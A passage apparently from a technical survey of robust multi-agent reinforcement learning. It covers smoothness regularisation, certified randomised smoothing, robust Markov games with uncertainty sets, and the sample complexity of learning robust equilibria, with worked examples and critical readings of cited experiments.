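| ERNIE without the Stackelberg gradient | −83.07 | −84.66 | −101.37 | −91.69 |

ERNIE did better than COMA in every column. It led by 15.6 points without a disturbance, 21.7 under the weaker noise, 10.8 under the stronger noise and 16.7 with the changed car speed. Since ERNIE was already ahead without a disturbance, much of the benefit seems to come from better training overall rather than from a slower decline under disturbance. The Stackelberg gradient improved the undisturbed reward but made little difference elsewhere.

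Copies of the four agents also controlled larger grids. With another algorithm, QCOMBO, ERNIE raised the reward from −402 to −217 on a four-by-four grid and from −321 to −153 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, ERNIE did slightly worse than the baseline on both grids. The robustness theorem doesn't cover changed dynamics, and smoothness probably helps only when the new conditions produce observations close to familiar ones.

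In four particle tasks, including cooperative navigation, ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG at every level of observation noise. But noise is a weak test compared with training new attackers against each finished policy, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for single agents. Smooth responses to observations also give little protection when an attacker overrides actions. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams trained with ERNIE won an average of 43% of their games under the Wolfpack attack, ranging from 17% to 93% across six tasks.

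### RoMFAC's action loss for large populations

Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, developed a similar penalty for teams with dozens of agents. They started from mean-field actor-critic (MFAC), in which each agent responds to the average action $\bar a$ of its neighbours instead of to each neighbour separately. If $z$ is the action an agent prefers in the true state $s$, its action loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{act}}=\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal B(s)}\big[-\log\pi(z\mid\hat s,\bar a)\big].$$

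PGD approximates the maximum. Unlike ERNIE's penalty, this loss also rewards confidence. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40% regardless of its observations, its policy is perfectly smooth and its ERNIE penalty is zero. But its action loss is $-\log 0.6\approx0.51$, which it can reduce by choosing the first action more often.

Zhou and Liu first trained without the action loss, then raised its weight from zero to a maximum, repeating this increase three times in a row. They tested RoMFAC in a battle between two teams of 64 agents each, using PGD attacks with a budget of 0.075. When all 64 agents on its team were attacked, RoMFAC won 90% of 50 games, while ordinary MFAC won none. Without an attack, RoMFAC won every game and MFAC won 66%.

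A version that raised the weight only once won 26% of its games under attack and 52% without an attack. The three-cycle version also trained for more rounds, which may explain part of the difference, but a competing method with three cycles won only 30% without an attack, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain all of it. RoMFAC was trained and tested against the same kind of attack, so these results don't show how it would perform against a learned attacker.

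### When the right action changes abruptly

Smoothness reduces performance when similar observations require different actions. If the right action differs between two observations a distance $d$ apart, a policy that always acts correctly at both needs $L_\pi\ge2/d$. At a distance of 0.1, $L_\pi$ must be at least 20. This can happen in cooperative navigation when two landmarks are almost equally far from an agent, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm. The harm is much greater if a small difference in position determines whether a robot clears an obstacle.

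Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, warns that an extremely smooth policy can lose the flexibility it needs to reach the best solution, and therefore enforces smoothness only locally. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the original implementation of local smoothing didn't smooth enough, and revised it. Bukharin and colleagues argue that an abrupt policy is usually fragile, so a smoother one may do better under disturbance even if it does worse without it. They suggest varying $\lambda$ with the state.

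*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests a smoothness penalty in four battles. In one, between two teams of three marines, the win rate without an attack fell from 98% to 34% after the penalty was added, but the regularised team won 97% of its games under FGSM. This gap is surprising because a smooth policy should behave similarly with and without a small perturbation. Guo and colleagues applied the penalty while training under FGSM attacks, so the team may have adapted to false observations at the expense of true ones. In the other three battles, the regularised team won at least 98% of its games without an attack. Across all four, it won 77% to 95% under PA-AD, while ordinary QMIX won at most 2%.

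### From noisy copies to a provable radius

Unlike a smoothness penalty, randomised smoothing can prove that an attack can't change a particular decision. The technique, which comes from image classification, makes many copies of an observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input in each copy, and runs the policy on each one. The agent then takes the most frequent action. This voting procedure is a new policy, called the smoothed policy.

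Suppose the winning action has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other action has a probability of at most $p_B$. The smoothed policy then keeps its action for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is its $\ell_2$ norm. The proof relies on the fact that a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. However irregular the underlying policy is, a shift of length $r$ can't lower the winner's probability below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ or raise a rival's above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. These two limits are equal when $r=R$.

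For example, if $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.128. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of this size evenly over 18 inputs can change each by 0.030. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to $0.1\sqrt{18}\approx0.42$, more than three times the radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides differences that the policy relies on. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the certified return of a smoothed single agent is significantly lower than its ordinary return. With continuous actions, almost any perturbation may change the action slightly, so *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) bounds how far the action can move.

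### Certifying several agents over many steps

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extends randomised smoothing to teams. A vote on joint actions would quickly become divided as agents are added. If each of three agents independently picks its usual action in 90% of the noisy copies, all three do so in only 73%. The method therefore computes a radius for each agent and uses the smallest as the team's radius at each step.

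The probabilities are estimated from a finite sample, so each certificate has a small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. Three agents acting for 25 steps need 75 certificates. With $\alpha=0.01$ and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake can reach 53%. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of certificates keeps this chance to at most $\alpha$ but makes each certificate harder to obtain. Mu and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued.

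The method also multiplies each agent's p-value by an estimate of how much its action affects the team's return, so an agent with little effect passes the test easily. This weakens the statistical guarantee, because doubling all rewards would double the multipliers and could change which agents pass. The team's radius also leaves out agents that fail the test.

Even correct action certificates don't bound the return if some actions remain uncertain. To bound it, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible episodes. When an agent's most frequent action fails the test, the search also tries its second most frequent one. The bound is the lowest total reward found. With four uncertain agents, one step can create $2^4=16$ branches. The search follows only one outcome for each joint action, so it doesn't cover environments where the same joint action can have different results.

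The experiments used two small games, with 10,000 noisy copies per decision. VDN, one of the training methods, estimates the team's return by adding up the agents' Q-values.

| Team | Radius, σ = 0.03 | Radius, σ = 0.1 | Return bound, σ = 0.1 | Return under PGD, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.0117 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 0.0144 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
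| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 0.0147 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | 0.0173 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The bounds are tight, since they are close to the returns under attack, but cover only very small perturbations. (The paper lists a radius of 0.284 for VDN in Switch at $\sigma=0.06$. This is probably a misprint for 0.0284, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies could certify only about 0.2.) A team can also have a large radius and still perform badly. In Switch, QMIX had a larger radius than VDN at both noise levels shown, but its certified return was −20.

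For single agents, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an alternative by Kumar and colleagues that certifies the total reward directly and allows the attacker to divide its budget among the steps as the episode unfolds.

### Adversarial training and smoothing in path finding

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Riad Ahmed combined adversarial training with two kinds of smoothing. Four agents had to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid within 64 steps. Each saw a 5×5 window showing obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal, for a total of 75 inputs. All four shared a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method.

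The first version, Adv-PPO, attacked 30% of the training observations using a frozen copy of the original policy. In early experiments, the attacker had changed along with the team, and the policy became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. Adv-PPO also penalised the largest KL divergence that PGD could find within a budget of 0.15, and the divergence under random noise of up to 0.08. The worst-case penalty started at zero so that the agents could learn the task first.

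The second version fine-tuned this policy for another 50,000 steps with a term called MACER, which penalises a decision if its estimated smoothing radius is below 0.2. The published formula counts votes among four noisy copies. This count has no useful gradient, so the code presumably uses action probabilities instead.

Success is the share of agents that reached their goals. The table shows averages over 21 attack and noise settings, and the worst setting for each policy.

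| Policy | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Mean radius of smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER applied after Adv-PPO by imitation | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Adv-PPO accounts for most of the improvement, but its attacked observations, two penalties and selection of the most robust saved version were not tested separately. MACER's contribution is also unclear. It hardly changed the radius it was meant to increase. Fine-tuning with MACER also raised the share of attacked observations to 40%, encouraged more exploration and gave the policy more training, and any of these could explain the higher success rates. Repeating the fine-tuning without the MACER term would have isolated its effect.

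The imitation version had the largest radius and the worst performance under attack. Ahmed trained it on episodes recorded from Adv-PPO, and its mistakes then led it into states those episodes didn't cover.

The worst-case figures are also uncertain. Ahmed attributes PPO's 2.5% to a single gradient step with a budget of 0.2. Yet with the same budget, PGD with five random starts left PPO at 72.5%, Adv-PPO at 79.2% and MACER at 82.5%. If one step can do so much more damage than a repeated search, the PGD tests probably missed much stronger attacks.

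The certified radii apply to the smoothed policies, but Ahmed recommends deploying the unsmoothed ones, which the radii don't cover. Without an attack, adding the vote lowered the success rate to about 65%. The radii are also small. If the attacker changes all 75 inputs equally, a radius of 0.141 covers a change of only 0.016 per input, far below the tested budget of 0.2.

The grid may explain why Adv-PPO lost no performance when there was no attack. An obstacle input is 0 for a free cell and 1 for a blocked one, so a policy can ignore changes of 0.2 and still respond sharply to a real wall. Distances in cooperative navigation vary continuously, so smoothing may reduce performance more there.

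## Planning for a wrong model of the environment

Smooth policies limit the effect of small observation errors, but they give no guarantee when the observations are accurate and the environment responds differently from the simulator, as with the weak motors in cooperative navigation. Methods for handling model errors usually assume that every agent sees the true state and that only the rewards or transition probabilities are uncertain. The agents then look for policies that work well across a set of possible models.

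### Uncertainty sets

An uncertainty set normally surrounds a nominal model $P^0$, which is usually the training simulator. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, measure how far another model $P$ is from it by total variation:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^0)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-P^0(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

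The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. A total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$ contains every distribution at a distance of at most $\sigma$ from its center.

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky and a safe action. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The safe action gives a reward of 7.5 immediately. In the nominal model, the risky action is worth 8, so the agent takes it. With a radius of 0.1, the probability of success may be as low as 0.7. The risky action is then worth 7 in the worst case, so the agent chooses the safe action instead. It does so whenever the radius exceeds 0.05.

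The result depends on which models the set contains. If the safe action led to a state worth 7.5 instead of giving an immediate reward, the same ball would include a model in which it leads to the state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The safe action's worst case would then be 6.75, and the agent would keep the risky one. A total-variation ball can include transitions that never happen in the nominal model. A set that limits the KL divergence of $P$ from $P^0$ excludes them, because that divergence is infinite when $P$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $P^0$.

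The contamination model is another common set. Here the nominal model holds with probability $1-\mu$, and anything at all may happen with probability $\mu$:

$$P=(1-\mu)P^0+\mu P',\qquad P'\ \text{arbitrary}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$, the risky action succeeds with probability at least 0.72, so its worst-case value is 7.2. The worst case is slightly lower under the total-variation ball because all 0.1 of the probability it moves can come from success, whereas contamination removes a tenth of the probability of success and a tenth of the probability of failure.

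### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

A complete model contains transition probabilities for every state and joint action, which leaves far too many combinations to check one by one. Researchers therefore usually assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for one state and joint action place no restriction on those for any other. The worst case then splits into many small problems, which a planner can solve backwards from the last step using a robust Bellman equation:

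$$V^{\pi}_{i,t}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U_i(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V^{\pi}_{i,t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{i,t}(s)$ is agent $i$'s worst-case return from step $t$ onward, and $\mathcal U_i(s,a)$ contains the transition probabilities that agent $i$ considers possible after joint action $a$ in state $s$. For a total-variation ball, the minimum is attained by moving probability $\sigma$ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. The agents see the state, so they can respond to each one separately, unless an attacker makes two states look the same.

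However, a rectangular set can be too pessimistic. Suppose a drone flies to a site and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and on each leg it chooses between the risky and the safe action above. The wind raises the chance of success on one leg by up to 0.1 and lowers it by the same amount on the other. If the drone takes the risky action on both legs, its expected total is 16 in any such wind. But a rectangular set includes a headwind on both legs, because the wind on one leg doesn't restrict the wind on the other, so the worst case for this plan is 14. The planner then chooses the safe action twice and earns 15.

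*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the assumption. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the errors for different joint actions are independent even within one state. The weaker $s$-rectangularity requires independence only between states. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, normally worth 10 each, and knows that an accident has made one worthless but not which one. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set must also allow for accidents on both routes, so every policy has a worst case of 0. An $s$-rectangular set can allow for just one accident, and flipping a coin then guarantees an average of 5.

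### Different worst models for different agents

In a robust Markov game, each agent $i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i$ and values a joint policy by its worst return over that set:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U_i}V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

A robust Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can raise this value by deviating alone.

Adding a second player to the risky choice shows how the agents' worst cases can differ. The players share a pot of 10, so player 2 receives whatever player 1 does not. The safe action gives them 7.5 and 2.5. In the nominal model, the risky action is worth 8 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. With a radius of 0.1, player 1 plans for a success probability of 0.7 and values the risky action at 7, while player 2 plans for a success probability of 0.9 and values it at 1. No environment can have both probabilities, and the two values now add up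 to 8 instead of 10. Both players prefer the safe action, although in the nominal game one player's gain was always the other's loss.

Shi and colleagues likewise point out that a zero-sum game generally stops being zero-sum when each player plans for its own worst model. They describe a robust game with $n$ agents as a game with $2n$ players, because each agent faces a separate adversary that picks the model.

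Teammates who share one reward and one uncertainty set avoid this conflict, since the same model is worst for all of them. For this case, *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2021) defines a robust team-optimal policy as one with the highest worst-case value. Such a policy always exists in the paper's finite, rectangular setting, and it is also a robust equilibrium. But teammates can still disagree if their uncertainty sets have different radii. An agent with a radius of 0.02 values the risky action at 7.8 and prefers it, while a teammate with a radius of 0.1 prefers the safe one.

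### Nature as an extra player

Robust games began in game theory and operations research. Huang, Cao and Wang recount that players in John Harsanyi's model of games with incomplete information had a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006) dropped the distribution and had each player of a one-shot game prepare for its worst payoffs. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall extended this approach to games with changing states in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* (2011), and proved that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions.

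In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied the framework to MARL. Their work was motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies that work in simulation often do badly on a real track. Using the 2011 theorem, they showed that a robust equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded). They model the uncertainty as an extra player called nature, which picks the worst model for each agent in every state. Nature can choose differently against each agent, like the separate adversaries of Shi and colleagues.

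Their algorithms concentrate on uncertain rewards. In the Q-learning version, every agent's Q-value moves towards a target that uses the reward nature would choose:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\bar r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi^*(a'\mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\bar r_i$ is nature's choice of reward for agent $i$, and $\pi^*$ is the agents' equilibrium policy under the current Q-values. The algorithm must find a new equilibrium at every update, which can be slow and requires the Q-values of all agents.

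Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that this converges for two agents if, at every stage of learning, the equilibrium either gives both agents their best possible outcome or is one where each agent benefits when the other deviates. They call these conditions restrictive and present the result as a proof of concept.

For larger problems they developed R-MADDPG, an extension of MADDPG without such a guarantee. Each agent has an additional "nature" network that outputs a pessimistic reward for each state and joint action, and the agent's critic learns from this output instead of the observed reward. The nature network learns to lower its output $x$, but a penalty keeps $x$ close to the observed reward $r$. In simplified form, it minimises the average of

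$$x+\eta\,(x-r)^2,$$

where the weight $\eta$ takes the place of a radius. The paper also outlines an extension to uncertain transitions that uses a contamination model.

### Tests under noisy rewards

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared R-MADDPG with MADDPG in four particle tasks, adding noise to the rewards during training. They also tested M3DDPG in two of the tasks, cooperative navigation and keep-away. Without noise, all three methods succeeded in almost every episode of cooperative navigation. At higher noise levels, MADDPG and M3DDPG had difficulty learning to cover all the landmarks, while R-MADDPG reached much higher success rates.

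In keep-away, one agent tries to occupy a target landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained with MADDPG.

| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 | 9.61 | 4.19 | 1.47 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

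R-MADDPG did best at all three noise levels, though its lead over M3DDPG at level 1 was small. Without noise, it spent 70% less time on the target than MADDPG, perhaps because it was too cautious. Caution doesn't explain why it did twice as well with a little noise as with none, but the confidence intervals for those two results overlap slightly, so part of the difference may be chance. In predator-prey, where three slow agents chase a fast one, the researchers were surprised that predators trained with R-MADDPG did better than MADDPG's even without noise. They touched MADDPG's prey 3.40 times per episode, compared with 2.31 for MADDPG's predators.

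These tests show whether a team can learn from noisy rewards. They are weaker evidence of whether the team can handle a gap between the training model and the real environment, because a trained policy no longer uses rewards. The noise was also centred on the true reward, so averaging many samples would remove most of it.

R-MADDPG may have gained its advantage partly through such averaging. If the nature network could fit every state and joint action exactly, its best output would be the average observed reward minus $1/(2\eta)$. With $\eta=0.1$, it would subtract 5 from every reward. This constant shift doesn't change which policy is best in episodes of fixed length, so the critic would learn from a less noisy version of the true reward. The poor keep-away result without noise suggests that the real network distorted rewards unevenly. The experiments don't separate the benefit of planning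 for the worst from the benefit of removing noise.

The same calculation shows why the shape of the uncertainty set matters. If every reward may be wrong by up to 1, independently of the others, the worst case lowers all of them by 1. The risky action's value falls from 8 to 7 and the safe action's from 7.5 to 6.5, so the agent still chooses the risky action.

### M3DDPG and hostile teammates

M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, places the uncertainty in the other agents. It extends MADDPG by having each agent assume that all the others act against it, even its teammates. *ROMAX* (2021) gives the objective of agent $i$ as

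$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B_{-i}}\ Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agent's deterministic policy with weights $\theta_i$, $o$ contains all the agents' observations, $a_{-i}$ contains the other agents' actions, and $\mathcal B_{-i}$ limits how far those actions may move from their usual values. The aim, according to *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a policy that still behaves well against strategies it never met in training.

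Changes in teammates' behaviour are closely related to model uncertainty, because they also change the environment an agent faces. But M3DDPG covers only changes that other agents could cause, so it doesn't prepare an agent for its own motors becoming weaker.

Finding the exact minimum is too expensive, so M3DDPG approximates $Q_i$ as linear near the current actions and moves each of the other agents' actions one gradient step in the direction that lowers it:

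$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha_j\nabla_{a_j}Q_i,\qquad j\neq i.$$

Training this way takes much less computation than solving the full problem, but *ROMAX* points out that it finds only a locally bad action. A much worse one may lie further away, so the agent can still fail against a very different opponent. The estimated minimum is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

The step is often tiny in practice. *SAJA* (2025) scales the perturbation in its M3DDPG baseline by 0.001, and Bukharin and colleagues tuned the step size between 0.00001 and 0.01 for each setting. With a gradient of size 10, a step size of 0.001 changes an action by 0.01. Without normalisation, doubling all the rewards would double this change. The step size is therefore hard to interpret as an assumption about how teammates might behave. When M3DDPG performs poorly as a baseline, a small step may be part of the reason.

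Larger steps have a drawback in cooperative tasks. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to steer into it whenever they are close, it may leave a landmark uncovered to avoid a collision that agent 2 would never cause. Expecting hostile actions makes more sense when the other agent is an opponent. In keep-away without reward noise, M3DDPG adversaries occupied the target for about 12 steps per episode against MADDPG agents, compared with 9.4 for MADDPG adversaries and 8.7 for R-MADDPG adversaries.

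### How a small error changes an equilibrium

Shi and colleagues use a game about illegal fishing to show how sensitive an ordinary equilibrium can be. At each step, a fisher chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and an officer decides whether to patrol. Legal fishing gives the fisher −1. Illegal fishing leads to a punishment worth −20 with probability $p$ and otherwise costs nothing, so its average is $-20p$. The fisher loses their licence after 100 punishments. (In this simplified game, patrols don't affect the chance of punishment.)

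The fisher prefers legal fishing when $20p>1$, so a small difference in $p$ around 0.05 can reverse the fisher's behaviour. In City A, $p=0.049$, so illegal fishing is worth −0.98. The fisher always fishes illegally, the officer patrols, and the fisher eventually loses the licence. In City B, $p=0.051$, so illegal fishing is worth −1.02. The fisher always obeys the law, the officer stays at home, and nobody is punished.

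In the robust version, both players allow $p$ to differ from its nominal value by up to 0.005. In city A, the worst case for illegal fishing is then $-20\times0.054=-1.08$, which is worse than −1. The fisher now obeys the law in both cities, and the two cities have the same equilibrium.

However, robustness moves the sudden change without removing it. With an uncertainty of 0.005, the fisher's choice changes at a nominal $p$ of 0.045, so two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 have the same ordinary equilibrium but different robust ones. Planning for the worst protects each player's worst-case return, but similar environments can still produce different behaviour.

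The size of the effect also depends on the player. The fisher loses little by using the wrong city's policy, since illegal fishing in city B yields only 0.02 less per step than legal fishing. The officer's payoff changes much more, from about 2.90 per step in city A to 1 in city B, because the game rewards the officer for encountering illegal fishing on patrol. The example involves uncertain rewards as well. Changing the transition probabilities alone would not change the equilibrium, because the number of past punishments doesn't affect either player's future return.

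### Caution and the choice of radius

A larger radius protects against more models but reduces the reward more when the nominal model is right. In the original example, a radius of 0.1 makes the agent earn 0.5 points less if the true success probability is the nominal 0.8, and 0.5 more if it is 0.7. If the probability is 0.8 in nine environments out of ten and 0.7 in the tenth, the risky action earns 7.9 on average, while the robust choice earns 7.5.

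This loss can grow over an episode because a rectangular set allows a disruption at every step. At a contamination level of $\mu=0.1$, the probability of at least one disruption in 25 steps is 93%. For a single agent or a team with a shared reward, planning for contamination is equivalent to ordinary planning with the discount factor lowered from $\gamma$ to $(1-\mu)\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $\mu=0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.855. A reward on the last of 25 steps then counts about 2% as much as one on the first, compared with 29% in ordinary planning. The robust team therefore neglects plans whose rewards come late.

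Total-variation balls have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1 and a ball of radius $\sigma$, an agent's robust values in different states can't differ by more than $1/\sigma$. With a radius of 0.1, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 10, even in an episode of 1,000 steps.

A very small radius, by contrast, can leave the agent's behavior unchanged. At 0.01, the risky action's worst case is 7.9, and the agent acts exactly as it would without robustness. Shi and colleagues criticize an earlier algorithm because its guarantee can require radii so small that robust training becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

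One way to choose the radius is to match it to the statistical error in the nominal model. If the estimate of 0.8 comes from 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.08 in each direction. A radius of 0.08 lowers the risky action's worst case to 7.2, so the agent chooses the safe action. With 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to 0.025 and the worst case rises to 7.75, so the agent chooses the risky action. But this works only if the trials come from the real environment. More trials in the simulator give a more precise estimate of the simulator, but they don't measure how far the simulator is from reality.

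Huang, Cao and Wang use a finite list of possible transition probabilities instead of a ball, partly because practical systems usually learn about their environment by sampling it. A finite list can exclude implausible models, but it may also leave out the real one.

With uncertain rewards, choosing a radius can amount to choosing the weight of a penalty. McMahan and colleagues prove that, for many uncertainty sets, a robust equilibrium is the same as an ordinary equilibrium of a game with a regularisation term, and that the radius sets the size of this term. For one agent choosing between two actions, if the vector of reward errors has length at most $\alpha$, the worst-case reward is

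$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\,\lVert\pi\rVert_2 .$$

The penalty is largest when the agent always takes the same action. With rewards of 8 and 7.5 and $\alpha=1$, always taking the better action has a worst case of 7, while taking it 69% of the time raises the worst case to about 7.09. The agent spreads its choices because the errors can't be large for both actions at once.

In practice, researchers often tune the radius or its substitute by trial and error. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that $\eta$ values of 0.001 and 0.01 were too low to keep nature within its uncertainty set. Values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, though the best choice depended on the task. In the idealised calculation above, $\eta=0.001$ would lower every reward by 500, compared with 0.5 at $\eta=1$. Such tuning can find a setting that performs well under the tested disturbances, but it doesn't show that the real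 environment lies inside the set.

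## What it costs to learn a robust equilibrium

Agents rarely know the nominal model's transition probabilities, so they have to estimate them from data. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of transitions it must observe to find an approximate robust equilibrium with high probability. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone.

The amount of data needed to learn a robust equilibrium depends on how the learner gets it. A generative model is a simulator that returns a next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset. In online learning, the agents play whole episodes and see only the states they reach. Online bounds usually limit the regret, which is the most any agent could have gained by deviating in each episode, summed over all episodes. If the regret grows with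 the square root of the number of episodes, halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes.

### Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway. A robot that goes through alone earns 1, a robot that waits earns 0, and each loses 10 if they collide. If they choose independently and follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/11, which earns them 0 on average. If they instead use a shared coin flip to decide which one goes, each earns 0.5 on average. If one robot ignored the coin while the other followed it, it would average −4.5 by always going and 0 by always waiting.

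The coin flip is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a joint policy under which no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations. The agents' random choices may depend on each other, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. A correlated equilibrium (CE) is stricter because agents also can't gain by deviating after seeing a recommendation. In the robust versions, each agent compares worst-case returns.

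Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reasons for settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A Nash equilibrium is hard to compute even in general two-player games, and the number of samples needed to learn one can grow exponentially with the number of players. A CCE only has to satisfy linear constraints, and players can approach one by learning separately. If each player does nearly as well on average as its best fixed action would have done, their average joint play is close to a CCE.

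A CCE has two drawbacks for a team. The agents need a shared source of randomness when they act, although they could agree on a list of random numbers beforehand. The team may also settle on a poor equilibrium, as with the swapped landmarks in cooperative navigation. Suppose ten agents have five buttons each, and a door opens for only one combination. If they all press wrong buttons, no agent can open the door by changing its own choice, so this is an equilibrium. Confirming that it is one takes 40 checks, four for each agent, whereas finding the right combination may take millions of attempts. Learning an equilibrium can take few attempts partly because it doesn't require finding the best joint action.

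### The curse of multiagency

The curse of multiagency means that the amount of data required grows with the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions but $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and an eleventh agent would multiply the number of joint actions by five. The curse arises easily in robust Markov games because the standard rectangular uncertainty set has a separate ball for every state and joint action.

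In distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), Shi and colleagues use a generative model to draw the same number of samples for every step, state and joint action. The observed frequencies serve as the nominal model. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes the worst-case value of each joint action and solves the resulting one-step game in every state. With total-variation balls and rewards between 0 and 1, it finds a robust Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE from about

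$$\frac{S\,H^3\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,D,\qquad D=\min\{H,\,1/\sigma_{\min}\},$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest radius of any agent.

For ten agents with five actions each, 100 states, 25 steps, a radius of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=1$, this comes to $1.5\times10^{14}$ samples. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same formula, except that the largest $A_i$ replaces the product. That change makes the lower bound in this example about $7.8\times10^7$, nearly two million times smaller.

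Planning for the worst case doesn't itself require more samples here. The best comparable bound for ordinary Markov games has $H$ in place of $D$, so the robust bound is 2.5 times smaller in the example. Large radii limit how much values can vary between states, so estimation errors matter less.

### Three ways to avoid the product

In an ordinary Markov game, the learner needs to estimate only how well each of an agent's actions does on average against the other agents' current policies. It can get an unbiased estimate by drawing the other agents' actions from those policies and observing one next state, so it never has to sample every joint action.

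Worst cases interfere with this averaging because the order of the two steps matters, as a small example from Wang shows. Suppose one joint action always leads to a state worth 0, another always leads to a state worth 1, and the other players make the two equally likely. With a total-variation radius of 0.5, the worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Averaging the transition probabilities first gives a 50% chance of each state, and the worst-case value is then 0. In addition, no estimate based on a single next state gives the correct worst-case value on average for every distribution.

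Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this curse by changing the uncertainty set. To build their "fictitious" set, they average the nominal probabilities over the other agents' actions, then place a total-variation ball around the result. Each agent has one ball for each pairing of a state with one of its own actions. The researchers argue that this matches behavioural experiments, in which people assess the risk of an overall expected outcome rather than each combination of other players' actions separately.

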